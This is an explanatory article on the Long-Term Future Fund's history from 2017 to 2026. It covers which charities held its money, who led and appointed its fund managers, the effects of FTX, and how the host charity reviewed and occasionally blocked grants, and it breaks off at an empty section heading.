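# The Long-Term Future Fund: who housed it, who ran it and who approved its grants

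## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and which organisations did it belong to?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations, and a small committee of fund managers recommended which projects should receive the money. It focused mainly on existential risks, meaning catastrophes that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and in its last years mostly on those from advanced AI. The fund opened in 2017 and closed in 2026. By then, according to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. The Transformative AI Fund, with a new team, replaced it.

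The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a project that collects donations into four funds and pays out grants from them. The other three funds cover global health and development, animal welfare, and the infrastructure of effective altruism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conferences and online forum and supports its local groups. CEA created EA Funds, which separated from CEA after almost four years and rejoined it in 2025.

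### A project inside a charity

The LTFF and EA Funds were legally parts of a larger charity, and neither was ever a legal entity of its own. A donor could easily have taken either for an independent organisation, because each had its own name, web page and people in charge. Similarly, a university's physics department has its own head and chooses its research, but the university owns the building, and anyone who wants to sue has to sue the university. When a charity lends its legal status to projects that largely run themselves, the arrangement is usually called fiscal sponsorship.

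According to an EA Funds (2017) update soon after the launch, a donation to any of the funds went to the charity then called CEA, which held the money until a fund manager recommended a grant. CEA then donated it to the recipient. For the LTFF's first grant, CEA gave $14,838.02 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which provides administrative and technical support to researchers. The initiative's founder had asked for $50,000, but the smaller sum was all the fund had at the time.

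Because the charity owned the money, its trustees, or board members, were legally responsible for it. The Charity Commission's *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation*, an entry in the official register for England and Wales, defines trustees as the people responsible for controlling a charity's work, management and administration on behalf of its beneficiaries. It lists Patrick Gruban, Eli Rose and Lincoln Quirk as the three trustees of the British charity behind EA Funds. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*, the trustees delegated daily operations to a director of operations and to the leader of each project.

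A charity's governing document sets out its charitable objects, the purposes on which its trustees may spend money. This charity's objects cover any purpose the trustees choose that English law counts as charitable, and they name three in particular: making charities more effective, educating people about the ethics of career choice, and relieving poverty. Reducing existential risk is not among the three, so the LTFF's grants presumably rested on the general wording.

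Restricted funds are donations that a charity may use only as the donor specified, or only for the purpose for which the charity raised them. Money given to EA Funds for grants was restricted, and the British charity held £3,962,294 of it on 30 June 2025. That figure covers all four funds and excludes any restricted money the sister charity in the United States held, so the LTFF's own balance cannot be determined from it.

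### Launch and separation, 2017 to 2020

According to EA Funds, CEA's staff conceived the project with two earlier experiments in mind. One was a donor lottery run by Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, in which donors pool their money and a random draw picks who decides where all of it goes. The other was the EA Giving Group, a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which donors recommend later grants) run by Nick Beckstead, who became the LTFF's first manager. They developed the idea further during Y Combinator's three-month programme for start-ups. CEA's staff took less than a month to get from concept to launch, on 28 February 2017.

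The launch was officially a three-month trial. CEA said it would judge the funds by recurring donations and by what the community thought of them. Before the three months ended, 403 donors had given $672,925, including $250,000 from one person. The LTFF's share of the total was $118,342. CEA decided to continue the funds. The donations were a reasonable ground for doing so, but the feedback was a weaker one. Only 23 people had answered a survey question on whether their gift would do more good through EA Funds than elsewhere, and readers disputed CEA's claim that the reaction had been positive overall.

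CEA kept the money inside its own charity because this reduced administration costs and fees, and let one website offer tax-deductible giving in both Britain and the United States. The funds also replaced the older Giving What We Can Trust, because CEA could make the same grants with fewer restrictions. The Charity Commission's *Governance Effective Ventures Foundation* records that the trust's money passed to the charity on 13 November 2017.

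For almost four years, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran EA Funds as one of its own programmes, under its executive director. CEA hired Jonas Vollmer to lead EA Funds in July 2020, and in December, once he had passed his probation, he began reporting to the board instead of the executive director. CEA made the change because it counted running too many disparate projects among its main past mistakes, and moving money was different from its other work of bringing people together. EA Funds was small, with the equivalent of two full-time staff and running costs of $190,000 in 2020, but it made $6.9 million of grants that year, and CEA thought it could do more with its own leader.

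The legal structure did not change. CEA continued to provide operational support, and the same board oversaw both projects. The terminology had become awkward because "CEA" could mean either a legal entity or an operational one. According to a footnote to the announcement, from 2021 EA Funds would accept donations "via the CEA legal entity" while raising money "independently of CEA (operational entity)".

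The charity later renamed itself Effective Ventures Foundation, usually shortened to Effective Ventures (EV), probably to end this confusion. The change came between that announcement and the winter of 2022–23, when its boards were already writing under the new name. The charity had started in 2011 as an umbrella for two young projects, the careers service 80,000 Hours and the giving pledge Giving What We Can. By late 2022 it housed eleven projects and three independent researchers, and the CEA that ran conferences was just one of those projects. So "CEA" in a document from 2018 may mean the charity that owned the LTFF's money, but in a document from 2024 it means the project that ran conferences, which did not own that money.

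Effective Ventures' *EV’s Structure and Charitable Status* describes "Effective Ventures" as an umbrella term for two charities, one British (EV UK) and one American (EV US), which are separate legal entities that sponsor projects together. EA Funds was a project of both.

### What the collapse of FTX changed

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The FTX Foundation had given money to EV, and two EV trustees held positions at the foundation. Beckstead, the LTFF's former manager, was the foundation's chief executive, and the philosopher William MacAskill was an adviser. In 2022, some EV projects had spent money that the foundation had promised but not yet paid.

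Fiscal sponsorship now exposed EA Funds to its sponsors' legal and financial problems, whatever its own dealings with FTX had been. The charities that held the LTFF's donations were the same ones that had to settle with the FTX estate. When Effective Ventures announced interim chief executives for the two charities, it explained that the problems arose at the charity level because the projects were not separate legal entities. It would therefore coordinate the projects' legal, financial and communications strategies much more than before. For the first months, staff and board members needed central approval for any public statement about FTX.

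The Charity Commission opened an inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022. It closed the inquiry on 3 January 2024 with formal advice to the charity, according to a summary of the regulator's report in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2026). The Commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX Foundation's money had gone unmanaged, or that a trustee had acted against the charity's interests. The law firm Mintz, which EV had hired to investigate, also found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud.

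EV settled with the bankruptcy estate for $26.8 million, which was all of the funds EV had received, according to Longterm Wiki. The summary of the Charity Commission's report gives a much smaller return of $4,246,503.16, probably because the inquiry concerned only the British charity, while the settlement covered both charities.

Meanwhile, EV was rebuilding itself. Before the collapse it had no chief executives, and volunteer board members made the decisions executives would normally make. In mid-2022 it had one in-house lawyer. Over the next two years both boards turned over completely, the finance and legal teams grew, and EV began running background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Board members had to disclose conflicts of interest whenever they voted.

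Some of the changes directly affected EA Funds. In early 2023 EV UK adopted a formal scheme of delegation, which sets out the powers the board passes to each project's leader. EV UK had also been the sole member of EV US, a position similar to that of a parent company, but it gave up that role in December 2022. From then on, the LTFF's legal owners were two affiliated charities, each with its own board and soon its own chief executive.

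In November 2023 the trustees of EV UK decided to move every project out into an independent entity. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced the plan together with the settlement and presented it as a step towards decentralising the EA ecosystem. Most of the projects wanted to leave. Sharing a charity also meant that one project's lawsuit or scandal could harm all the others, and the projects disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Board members spent far more time on EV than charity trustees usually spend, but still had too little for each project.

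The exits took longer than the two years EV had allowed. The Centre for the Governance of AI left in November 2024, the research group Forethought in February 2025, 80,000 Hours in March and the teenage fellowship Non-Trivial in April. CEA had announced its intention to leave in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* in January 2024. Open Philanthropy, the large funder that also paid EA Funds' operating costs, helped pay for CEA's exit. Its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024) records a $460,000 grant to EV for this purpose and a simultaneous grant to EV's American arm.

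### The merger with CEA

EA Funds also had to either set up its own charity or join an existing one. In April 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced that it and EA Funds would leave EV together as one organisation, called CEA, with a target date of 1 July 2025. CEA's chief executive, its chief of staff and the project lead of EA Funds wrote the announcement.

Their most persuasive reason was stability. They wrote that running a non-profit that raises money and makes grants in several countries is "devilishly difficult", and they judged EA Funds most likely to survive inside CEA, which was already building its own operations staff. This is hard to dispute for such a small project, since only four people moved from EA Funds to CEA's payroll in 2025. An independent EA Funds would have needed a board, auditors and lawyers on two continents before it paid its first grant.

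They also expected the merger to help with fundraising. CEA could promote the funds through its events and networks, and more donors would make the movement less dependent on Open Philanthropy. The dependence was real. Open Philanthropy supplied £7.1 million of EV UK's £12.1 million income in the year to June 2025, and one of the three trustees, Eli Rose, worked there. (It did not pay for the grants that EA Funds made, only for the cost of running the project.)

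Results since then are a weak test of this second argument. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) reported that the Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. But that fund had hired a full-time chair before the merger, and the director of EA Funds later attributed its growth to full-time leadership. The LTFF, which had no full-time chair, spent the same period in what CEA called "maintenance mode". The merger gave the LTFF a more secure home but, at least in the first half-year, made few other changes that a donor would have noticed.

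The post acknowledged a tension between the aim of spreading funding more widely and a merger that might make it harder for CEA's competitors to get funding. It also accepted that grantmakers inside CEA might lean towards CEA's interests "in a way we cannot entirely eliminate or correct for". It responded that both sides shared a larger goal than protecting CEA's programmes from competition or criticism, but this was a statement of intent with no mechanism to enforce it.

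Concerns about centralisation date back to the start of EA Funds. In a comment on the 2017 update, someone who raised money for projects complained that donors were concentrating around the funds, which left applicants rejected by the managers with nobody else to ask. Another commenter pointed out that when there are many independent funders, a bad project needs only one of them to approve it. Both points are valid. The risk of bias towards CEA was probably smaller for the LTFF than for its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community building, CEA's own area of work. Few of the LTFF's typical applicants, such as AI safety researchers, competed with CEA, which organises conferences.

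The other acknowledged drawback was a loss of focus. Many of the same people were handling both the merger and the exit from EV, and EA Funds would continue to take up managers' time afterwards. Applicants were affected immediately, because EV and CEA stopped processing new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July 2025, and successful applicants in that period had to wait until August for their money. The decision is also somewhat ironic, since CEA had let EA Funds go in 2020 to concentrate on fewer things. The 2025 post mentions the earlier union in one bracketed sentence and does not discuss why it ended.

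Donors were assured that whatever a fund had raised, before or after the merger, would remain restricted to that fund's grants. CEA could not move it to another fund or spend it on its own running costs. Fund managers would still recommend grants, and CEA would take over the checks that EV had carried out. A later edit to the post added that CEA would consider renaming any fund whose staff or methods changed sharply, and the LTFF's replacement in 2026 had a new name.

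### Who held the money after July 2025

The two projects merged on schedule, becoming one organisation within EV on 1 July 2025, according to CEA and to EV UK's audited accounts. The departure from EV did not happen on schedule, so the reporting line changed under the same legal owner, as it had in December 2020.

| Period | Legal owner of the LTFF's money | Whom EA Funds reported to |
|---|---|---|
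| February 2017 to December 2020 | The charity then named Centre for Effective Altruism, with its American counterpart | The executive director of the CEA project |
| December 2020 to June 2025 | The same charities, renamed Effective Ventures during this period | The charity's board; after FTX, EV also had chief executives |
| From July 2025 | Effective Ventures (EV UK and EV US), pending CEA's exit | CEA's leadership |

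CEA next aimed to leave EV in early to mid-2026. By then it was the last project in EV, and a reader asked why it still wanted to leave. CEA replied that it wanted a structure built for one organisation, which would need only one chief executive instead of the two that EV's structure required. In April 2026 CEA's website still described it as an Effective Ventures project. By August the American charity's donation page, *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Inc*, was directing CEA's supporters to a new body, *Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc*, but still described the exit as under way.

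The footer of the EA Funds website, dated 2017–2026, lists the two Effective Ventures charities as the legal home, but it may be out of date, since it also lists an affiliation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has shut. The two charities were the LTFF's legal owners for at least most of its last year. It is unconfirmed whether the fund's remaining balance passed to the new American body before the fund closed.

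## Who led EA Funds, and who chose the people recommending grants?

The head of EA Funds ran the whole project, including its staff, website and recruitment of fund managers, while the chair of the LTFF led one committee of fund managers within it. The roles were also separate at the EA Infrastructure Fund. When a forum user asked about that fund shortly after FTX collapsed, Caleb Parikh, who posts as calebp, replied that he ran EA Funds but that Max Daniel chaired the fund.

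| Period | Head of EA Funds | Leader of the LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 to autumn 2018 | CEA staff | Nick Beckstead, sole manager |
| Autumn 2018 to July 2019 | CEA staff | Matt Fallshaw, chair |
| July 2019 to February 2021 | CEA staff, then Jonas Vollmer from July 2020 | Matt Wage, chair |
| February 2021 to 2022 | Jonas Vollmer | Asya Bergal, chair |
| 2022 to late 2023 | Caleb Parikh | Asya Bergal, chair |
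| Late 2023 to 2025 | Caleb Parikh | Caleb Parikh, acting chair |
| From January 2026 | Loïc Watine | CEA sought a full-time head |

### From one manager to a committee

Beckstead, a trustee of the charity then called CEA, managed both the LTFF and the fund for building the EA community. He was also a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, where he had far more money to allocate. By July 2018 the LTFF had made only one small grant, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and held more than $1 million.

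That month, a member of the community complained about this in a long forum post. The managers of the global health and animal welfare funds also had demanding jobs elsewhere, but both had paid out large sums that spring. CEA's description of the LTFF on the fund's page had also misled donors. It said that Beckstead had a record of funding newer organisations and that this was likely to continue. But in April, Beckstead had written that he lacked the time to vet unsolicited proposals from small new projects. He expected to make grants about once a year, largely to organisations he already knew.

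Beckstead replied that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, so he had concentrated on its larger budget. He regretted the wording on the fund's page, and he agreed that a manager with more time would be better if CEA could find a qualified one. He had also just recommended grants that would use up all the money.

Those grants did not settle the argument. More than $1 million from his two funds went to five organisations that most donors already knew, including CEA itself, and he justified the grants in one paragraph and four bullet points. One donor argued that it made sense to defer to him because his day job was working out which organisations would do the most good. He did have that expertise, but the critics had the better case, because donors could have supported the same organisations themselves much sooner.

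In autumn 2018 CEA replaced Beckstead with a committee, and acknowledged that it had made the change largely in response to feedback from donors and the community. The chair, Matt Fallshaw, had co-founded the company Bellroy and spent almost half his working time on projects of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He chose Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as the other members, in consultation with the CEA employee responsible for EA Funds. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser.

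One commenter objected that none of the five committee members seemed to be an expert researcher, although they would be judging research proposals. Fallshaw answered that he had picked people for their intelligence, knowledge and connections, and that the committee would consult outside experts when it lacked the knowledge to assess a grant. The commenter replied that expert researchers should evaluate every research proposal the fund received, just as only medical experts could properly assess a vaccine project. Fallshaw's plan to consult experts was reasonable, but it depended on the members recognizing when they needed help.

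Fallshaw stepped down in July 2019 and Wage became chair. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019), CEA and the fund chairs agreed on the new appointments after consulting fund managers and outside advisers. A colleague wrote in a comment on the forum version that Fallshaw had mentioned only a lack of time in an email to the committee.

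### What Vollmer changed

EA Funds had no leader of its own until July 2020, when CEA hired Vollmer to lead it. He had run the Center on Long-Term Risk and had advised the LTFF's committee since 2018. He became independent of CEA's executive director in December 2020.

During 2020, EA Funds addressed several complaints that donors had made the year before. Some donors had expected the LTFF to support climate change charities, for example, so staff rewrote its page to make clear that climate change would not be a focus. They also clarified the policy on conflicts of interest, improved due diligence and drafted guidelines for avoiding harmful grants. CEA credited Vollmer with much of the progress, but he arrived halfway through the year, so some of the work may have preceded him.

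Donors seemed happier with EA Funds by the end of the year, though a change in the survey question probably accounts for some of the increase. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average likelihood of recommending EA Funds rose from 7.1 at the beginning of the year to 8.5 at the end. About 500 people answered each survey. The earlier survey asked about recommending EA Funds to "a friend or colleague", and the later one added "with interests similar to your own", so a donor who would never mention existential risk to most colleagues could now give a high score. Satisfaction with the LTFF's grants was 7.5, lower than the 8.2 for both the global health and animal welfare funds.

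Vollmer's most lasting change was to how fund managers were appointed. CEA had recruited them case by case, for no fixed period. EA Funds now introduced two-year terms, after which a manager could reapply.

### The appointment round of 2020–21

The first round ran from December 2020 to February 2021 and covered three funds, including the LTFF. Vollmer and Sam Deere, EA Funds' head of technology, described it in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*, published under their forum names (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021). EA Funds asked existing managers, trustees and advisers to nominate people, and the nominees could suggest others. It did not advertise the positions publicly. Sixty-six new candidates applied, and some existing managers reapplied.

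Candidates evaluated a grant and wrote down ideas for "active grantmaking", which means helping to create new projects instead of waiting for applications. Candidates for chair also wrote about the fund's strategy. Some candidates submitted existing work instead, such as a test from an earlier application to Open Philanthropy. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded each piece without knowing who had written it. Interviews and references followed.

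Vollmer and three of the charity's trustees (Beckstead, Claire Zabel and Owen Cotton-Barratt) made the final decisions. They withdrew from some discussions because of conflicts of interest. For the LTFF they appointed Asya Bergal as chair, with Oliver Habryka and Adam Gleave as the other permanent managers. Three guest managers joined for the first round of grants, which was also a probationary period for the new appointees.

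EA Funds justified the private search mainly on grounds of trust. Fund managers controlled a lot of money and saw sensitive information, and EA Funds thought it would struggle to vet strangers. It also argued that well-connected managers do better. As evidence, it reported that people recommended directly by its own contacts scored substantially higher on the anonymised tests than people suggested by other candidates or community members. But nobody could apply without an invitation, so this compares closer contacts with more distant ones and cannot show how candidates from a public search would have done.

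Blind grading protected candidates from favouritism at one stage, but it could not correct for who was invited, and informal references counted again at the end. Vollmer and Deere recognised that relying on such references could create an echo chamber, while relying on tests could exclude a good candidate who had a bad day. They compromised between the two and said they were unsure this was right.

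They said one aim was to appoint people who did not already control a large budget elsewhere, for example as a programme officer at a foundation. Yet Bergal had just accepted a job at Open Philanthropy. They disclosed this in the announcement and expected the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, but did not say what these were.

### From Vollmer to Parikh

Vollmer was soon considering other work. In a recruitment notice written around the end of 2021, EA Funds said it was open to finding a new executive director because Vollmer might be a good fit for projects that look for talented people. EA Funds then had two full-time staff and 16 part-time fund managers. It later decided not to create any of the advertised roles.

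On 3 April 2022, Vollmer and two colleagues announced the Atlas Fellowship in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. The fellowship was a scholarship and summer programme for about 100 secondary school students. Vollmer's forum profile lists EA Funds as a previous job. The exact date of the handover is unclear, but Parikh was running EA Funds in the aftermath of FTX's collapse that November. He had previously been a contractor for CEA and a research assistant at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. His title in 2025 was project lead, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

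### The overlap with Open Philanthropy

Bergal started at Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after she became chair of the LTFF. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, joined the same team in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised them both. She also sat on the board of EV UK, and in that role she regularly met the head of EA Funds to discuss daily problems and strategy. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, published in 2023, Open Philanthropy had paid EA Funds' entire operations budget over the previous year and a substantial share of the two funds' budgets.

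On paper, one person at Open Philanthropy, a major funder, supervised two of the fund chairs in their day jobs and also advised the head of EA Funds. This does not prove that Open Philanthropy controlled the LTFF's choices. Most of the fund's money came from other donors, Open Philanthropy attached few restrictions to its own grants, and its employees did their EA Funds work as volunteers.

The influence was probably more indirect. Several fund managers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either the head of EA Funds or the responsible grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought necessary. Becca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, wrote in a comment on Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that managers had little time to evaluate large or unusual projects, so they tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of the applicant. When two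 funders rely on the same opinion, an applicant rejected by one is likely to be rejected by the other.

### The separation in 2023

Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the separation in early 2023. Daniel was to step down as chair on 2 August and Bergal in October. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone hold both jobs again. Parikh would meet another board member instead of Zabel.

EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted another visibly independent funder after the collapse of FTX and its grantmaking programme, the Future Fund. They hoped this would bring more variety to funding decisions, make small projects less reliant on one source of money, and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could support work that Open Philanthropy considered less promising. Both also wanted to be less exposed to each other's mistakes.

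Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a donation match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to the LTFF or the EA Infrastructure Fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. This let other people's judgement determine how much it gave. It would not match donations from the very largest funders, because the funds might then become dependent on one of them. Zabel cautioned donors against reading the match as a strong endorsement.

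The LTFF believed it could spend $1 million a month on good projects. It expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would raise to $360,000, leaving a monthly shortfall of $640,000. EA Funds calculated that an extra $1.27 million from donors over six months would close the gap, but it overlooked the cap on the match. Open Philanthropy would give at most $3.5 million, so spending $6 million over those six months would require at least $2.5 million from other donors, about $1.78 million more than the donations already expected. By the end of August, EA Funds was describing both funds as unusually short of money.

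Staffing was the other difficulty. LTFF managers generally worked between three and ten hours a week, and most had other jobs they considered more important. Wage, Toner, Gleave, Evan Hubinger and Kagan all left while Bergal was on the committee. Meanwhile, applications grew from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. Bergal wrote that the chair had once been little more than a fund manager who assigned applications, but that she now felt she was "half-heartedly managing a small team". She had no formal authority as the team's manager, and Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds.

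Bergal and Kagan disagreed about whom to recruit. Bergal had tried appointing people she thought were weaker, and found that checking their evaluations took more of her time. Kagan thought the fund was recruiting from too narrow a group and should accept people with less expertise and more time, provided they had proper support. Bergal's experience was with part-time managers who had little training, so it does not count strongly against Kagan's proposal. Both saw hiring a full-time chair as a way to improve the fund.

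EA Funds advertised for a full-time LTFF chair in October 2023, but the fund never got one. Parikh served as acting chair while continuing to lead EA Funds. After the separation, Open Philanthropy's employees no longer chaired the fund, but Parikh now held both the chair's post and the role that would normally supervise it.

The financial separation was only partial. Open Philanthropy made two further grants totalling $602,000 for EA Funds' operating expenses, mostly the salaries of people handling operations and grant logistics, and was still paying these costs at the time of the 2025 merger. Parikh no longer needed Open Philanthropy's money to fund a particular applicant, but he would have struggled to process applications without it.

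### Full-time heads

EA Funds recruited a new leader as part of its merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In *CEA is hiring for a Director of EA Funds*, CEA sought someone who could eventually move at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The director would report to CEA's chief executive, and the existing leadership would stay in place during the search, according to CEA's *Director, EA Funds*. Oscar Howie, CEA's chief of staff, reported in the *EA Organization Updates thread* (2026) that Loïc Watine took the job in January 2026.

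Three months later, in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, Watine called the need for full-time leadership of each fund "a very obvious lesson". Part-time managers had useful expertise and contacts, but they could not also develop a strategy, look for promising projects and build relationships with donors. Some applicants had waited too long for decisions. His model was the Animal Welfare Fund, which had grown rapidly under a full-time leader. That is one fund in a different field, so full-time leadership might not have helped the LTFF as much.

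By then CEA was already looking for someone to lead a new version of the LTFF. The new head would report to Watine and decide the fund's strategy, scope and new name, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head of the Long-Term Future Fund*. They would also build their own team, much as Fallshaw had in 2018, but they would be a full-time employee with a manager.

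## Who had the final say on a grant?

The charity that held the LTFF's money had the final say. It checked the grants that fund managers recommended and could refuse to pay, but it almost never did. The public record contains only one outright refusal, in 2019, and a private donor then paid for the project. In practice, the fund managers chose nearly everything the LTFF supported, though they had to keep the charity's limits in mind.

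### From application to payment

Parikh listed the steps in reply to applicants who had complained about long waits in 2023. EA Funds assigned each application to one fund manager, who evaluated it, often after writing to the applicant and checking references. The other managers voted. The fund chair then reviewed the evaluation, and outside advisers reviewed the application. The chair told the applicant the decision, but an approved grant still had to pass a legal review before the charity paid it.

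In 2019 the managers voted in a shared spreadsheet, where each could also suggest an amount, and settled the final list by discussion. Anyone who had a conflict of interest, or suspected that a colleague had one, left a comment beside the application.

Some LTFF managers also made grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which had a similar process. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the first manager writes an assessment of the application and scores it from -5 to +5. The others read the assessment and add their own scores, and the managers approve the application if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers then check matters the managers know less about, especially charity law, and almost all approved applications pass. If the LTFF's managers also read a colleague's assessment before voting, its writer probably had more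 influence than the other voters.

The managers did most of the work on each grant. In a comment on *Effective Altruism Funds Project Updates* (2019), Sam Deere roughly estimated that CEA spent $750 of staff time processing each grant. He valued the time of a typical committee of four volunteers at $2,000 to $4,000 per recommendation.

The legal review could still hold up a grant for a long time. Parikh reported that applications from the previous 90 days, across all of EA Funds, had taken 25 days on average, but a few had taken far longer. He said typical causes were a complicated legal issue and a bug in the tracking software. One successful applicant blamed a stressful wait on overworked staff and "a tough legal situation", at EV in general and for that grant.

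### What each host could refuse

In 2017 the charity then called CEA housed the fund, and its board had to approve every grant because donations to EA Funds legally belonged to CEA. One of the two people at CEA who received the managers' recommendations explained the arrangement to a forum user. The managers did not discuss their choices with CEA in advance, and CEA did not influence them. The board might refuse a grant that violated the fund's stated goals or did not fit CEA's broad charitable mission, but CEA expected both cases to be unlikely.

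These grounds left the board some discretion, because the LTFF's goal was to improve the long-term future and reasonable people disagree about which projects do that.

By 2019 CEA's staff were running due diligence on each recommendation, checking that it fitted the charity's objects and that CEA could make the payment. The managers warned in their April announcement that everything in it was only a recommendation until these checks were complete.

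The managers were still only advisers after the charity became Effective Ventures (EV). EA Funds' *Why might some people choose not to donate to Effective Altruism Funds?* compares the arrangement to a donor-advised fund, with EV as the sponsoring charity. The sponsor of such a fund can reject the donor's advice. EA Funds' *Frequently Asked Questions* has an entry on disagreements between EV and the fund managers. Legally, EV's trustees would have had the final say, because they were responsible for the payment.

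EV also occasionally influenced what the LTFF published. In a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), a post about that April's grant recommendations, someone writing for the fund explained that parts of the appendix were a compromise with "other parties at EV" and warned that they might confuse readers.

When EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in July 2025, CEA took over the review. CEA described it as covering due diligence and legal compliance, much like EV's. The description did not include reassessing whether a project was worth funding. EV's trustees remained legally responsible for the money while CEA was still part of EV.

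The change of reviewer also shows that the two stages were separate, because EA Funds continued to accept and evaluate applications during that summer's pause in payments. CEA's programme for local EA groups had the same pause. In *Important announcement for groups* (2025), CEA told the groups that due diligence meant giving their bank details and answering questions intended to prevent fraud, such as whether they had conflicts of interest.

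### Three grants in 2019

The grant rounds of April and August 2019 show the charity's power most clearly. In April the managers recommended grants worth $923,150. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the fund paid $875,150 to 21 recipients. The other $48,000 had been recommended for Lauren Lee and Mikhail Yagudin.

The managers had recommended $20,000 for Lee to help people working on EA and existential risk avoid burnout and become more productive, but the grant did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, and CEA declined it as outside the fund's "historical scope". A private donor who knew about the application then paid for it.

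A reviewer of AI safety charities criticised the managers for resubmitting a grant that had already attracted harsh criticism on the forum. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, replied that the resubmission was not a second endorsement. He explained that legal problems had taken so long to resolve that CEA did not properly evaluate the grant until the following round. He thought the managers should help applicants fix such problems rather than reject good projects over them.

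CEA had named scope as a possible ground for refusal in 2017, but it is hard to see how CEA applied that test here. The LTFF paid $23,000 for productivity coaching for effective altruists in the same round as Lee's revised proposal, according to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019). The two projects look very similar from their one-line descriptions, though the details may have differed in important ways.

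Concern about the fund's reputation may also have played a part. Critics had described Lee's grant as the LTFF giving money to its friends. Habryka wrote in a comment on *Effective Altruism Funds Project Updates* that people considered it by far the fund's riskiest grant. He thought they were worried about bad publicity and about managers abusing their position, since nobody he had talked to expected the project itself to do much harm.

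However, personal connections alone did not stop a payment. In the August round, Alex Zhu disclosed that one successful applicant had been living with him when he made the grant. Another was a friend from university, and a third grant went to a software company run by a friend and former housemate. The fund paid all three grants, which totaled $53,000. For the applicant who had lived with Zhu, EA Funds also published Habryka's opinion to compensate for the possible conflict of interest.

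Yagudin's $28,000 was to buy copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that teaches scientific thinking, as prizes at two international mathematics competitions for school students. Habryka explained that the money was needed urgently and CEA could not finish its due diligence in time. A private donor paid before CEA had decided.

In August the managers recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches people to reason more effectively. The LTFF had given CFAR the same amount in April, but this time CEA's board had concerns. A private donor again paid before the board decided. Habryka expected the board would eventually have approved the grant, though he was not certain.

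This was a large grant for the LTFF, equal to more than a third of the $415,697 it paid out in the August round. EA Funds listed CFAR among applicants who had found other funding or changed their plans, so anyone reading the list would have assumed that CFAR no longer needed the money. Habryka mentioned the board's concerns when a reader asked which grants CEA had rejected.

He answered that CEA had only ever rejected one grant, Lee's. That is accurate, but it understates CEA's power, because CEA could also keep the LTFF from making a grant by deciding too slowly, as happened with Yagudin and CFAR.

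CEA's power made much less difference to the applicants, because all three projects went ahead with a total of $198,000 from private donors. That depended on having donors who knew about the applications and could act quickly, and a less well-connected applicant might have received nothing.

### Influence without refusals

There appears to be no public record of the host refusing an LTFF grant after 2019, but this is only weak evidence that it never did. Grantees could opt out of public reports by mid-2021, according to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *July 2021*, and EA Funds had little reason to publicise an application that failed at the last stage.

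The managers also began referring some grants to private funders themselves. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) records two referrals, worth $120,000 together. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, explains two more from later that year, worth $110,000 together. The managers had recommended $50,000 for open-ended research by John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, but worried that some of the research might fall outside what a charity could fund. They had also recommended $60,000 for Peter Hartree, formerly of 80,000 Hours, to study independently, but it can be hard to prove that independent study benefits the public.

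The managers redirected these grants before the LTFF paid, because of the host's legal position, so the host did not itself refuse them. As in 2019, a private funder paid for a project that the LTFF's managers had chosen. The managers later decided they had been too cautious about Wentworth, and intended to make similar grants through EA Funds in future.

The heads of EA Funds had quite different attitudes to these limits. In *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think* (2021), Vollmer encouraged people to assume that EA Funds could support their project. He wrote that it had few constraints and was good at finding ways around them, apart from some legal ones. If it was the wrong funder for a project, such as a for-profit start-up, it could pass the application to someone else.

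Five years later, Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that he had found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider" around CEA's operational realities. He said most grants had caused no difficulty, but many of the ones that excited him most were unusual and took a disproportionate amount of time.

The two accounts probably differ partly because Vollmer was trying to attract applicants, while Parikh was explaining why he wanted to leave. The host had also become more cautious after FTX collapsed. Parikh's account is better evidence of the host's influence than the number of refusals, because a manager who knows that a proposal will cause months of legal work may never recommend it to the host.

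### Grants to the host's own projects

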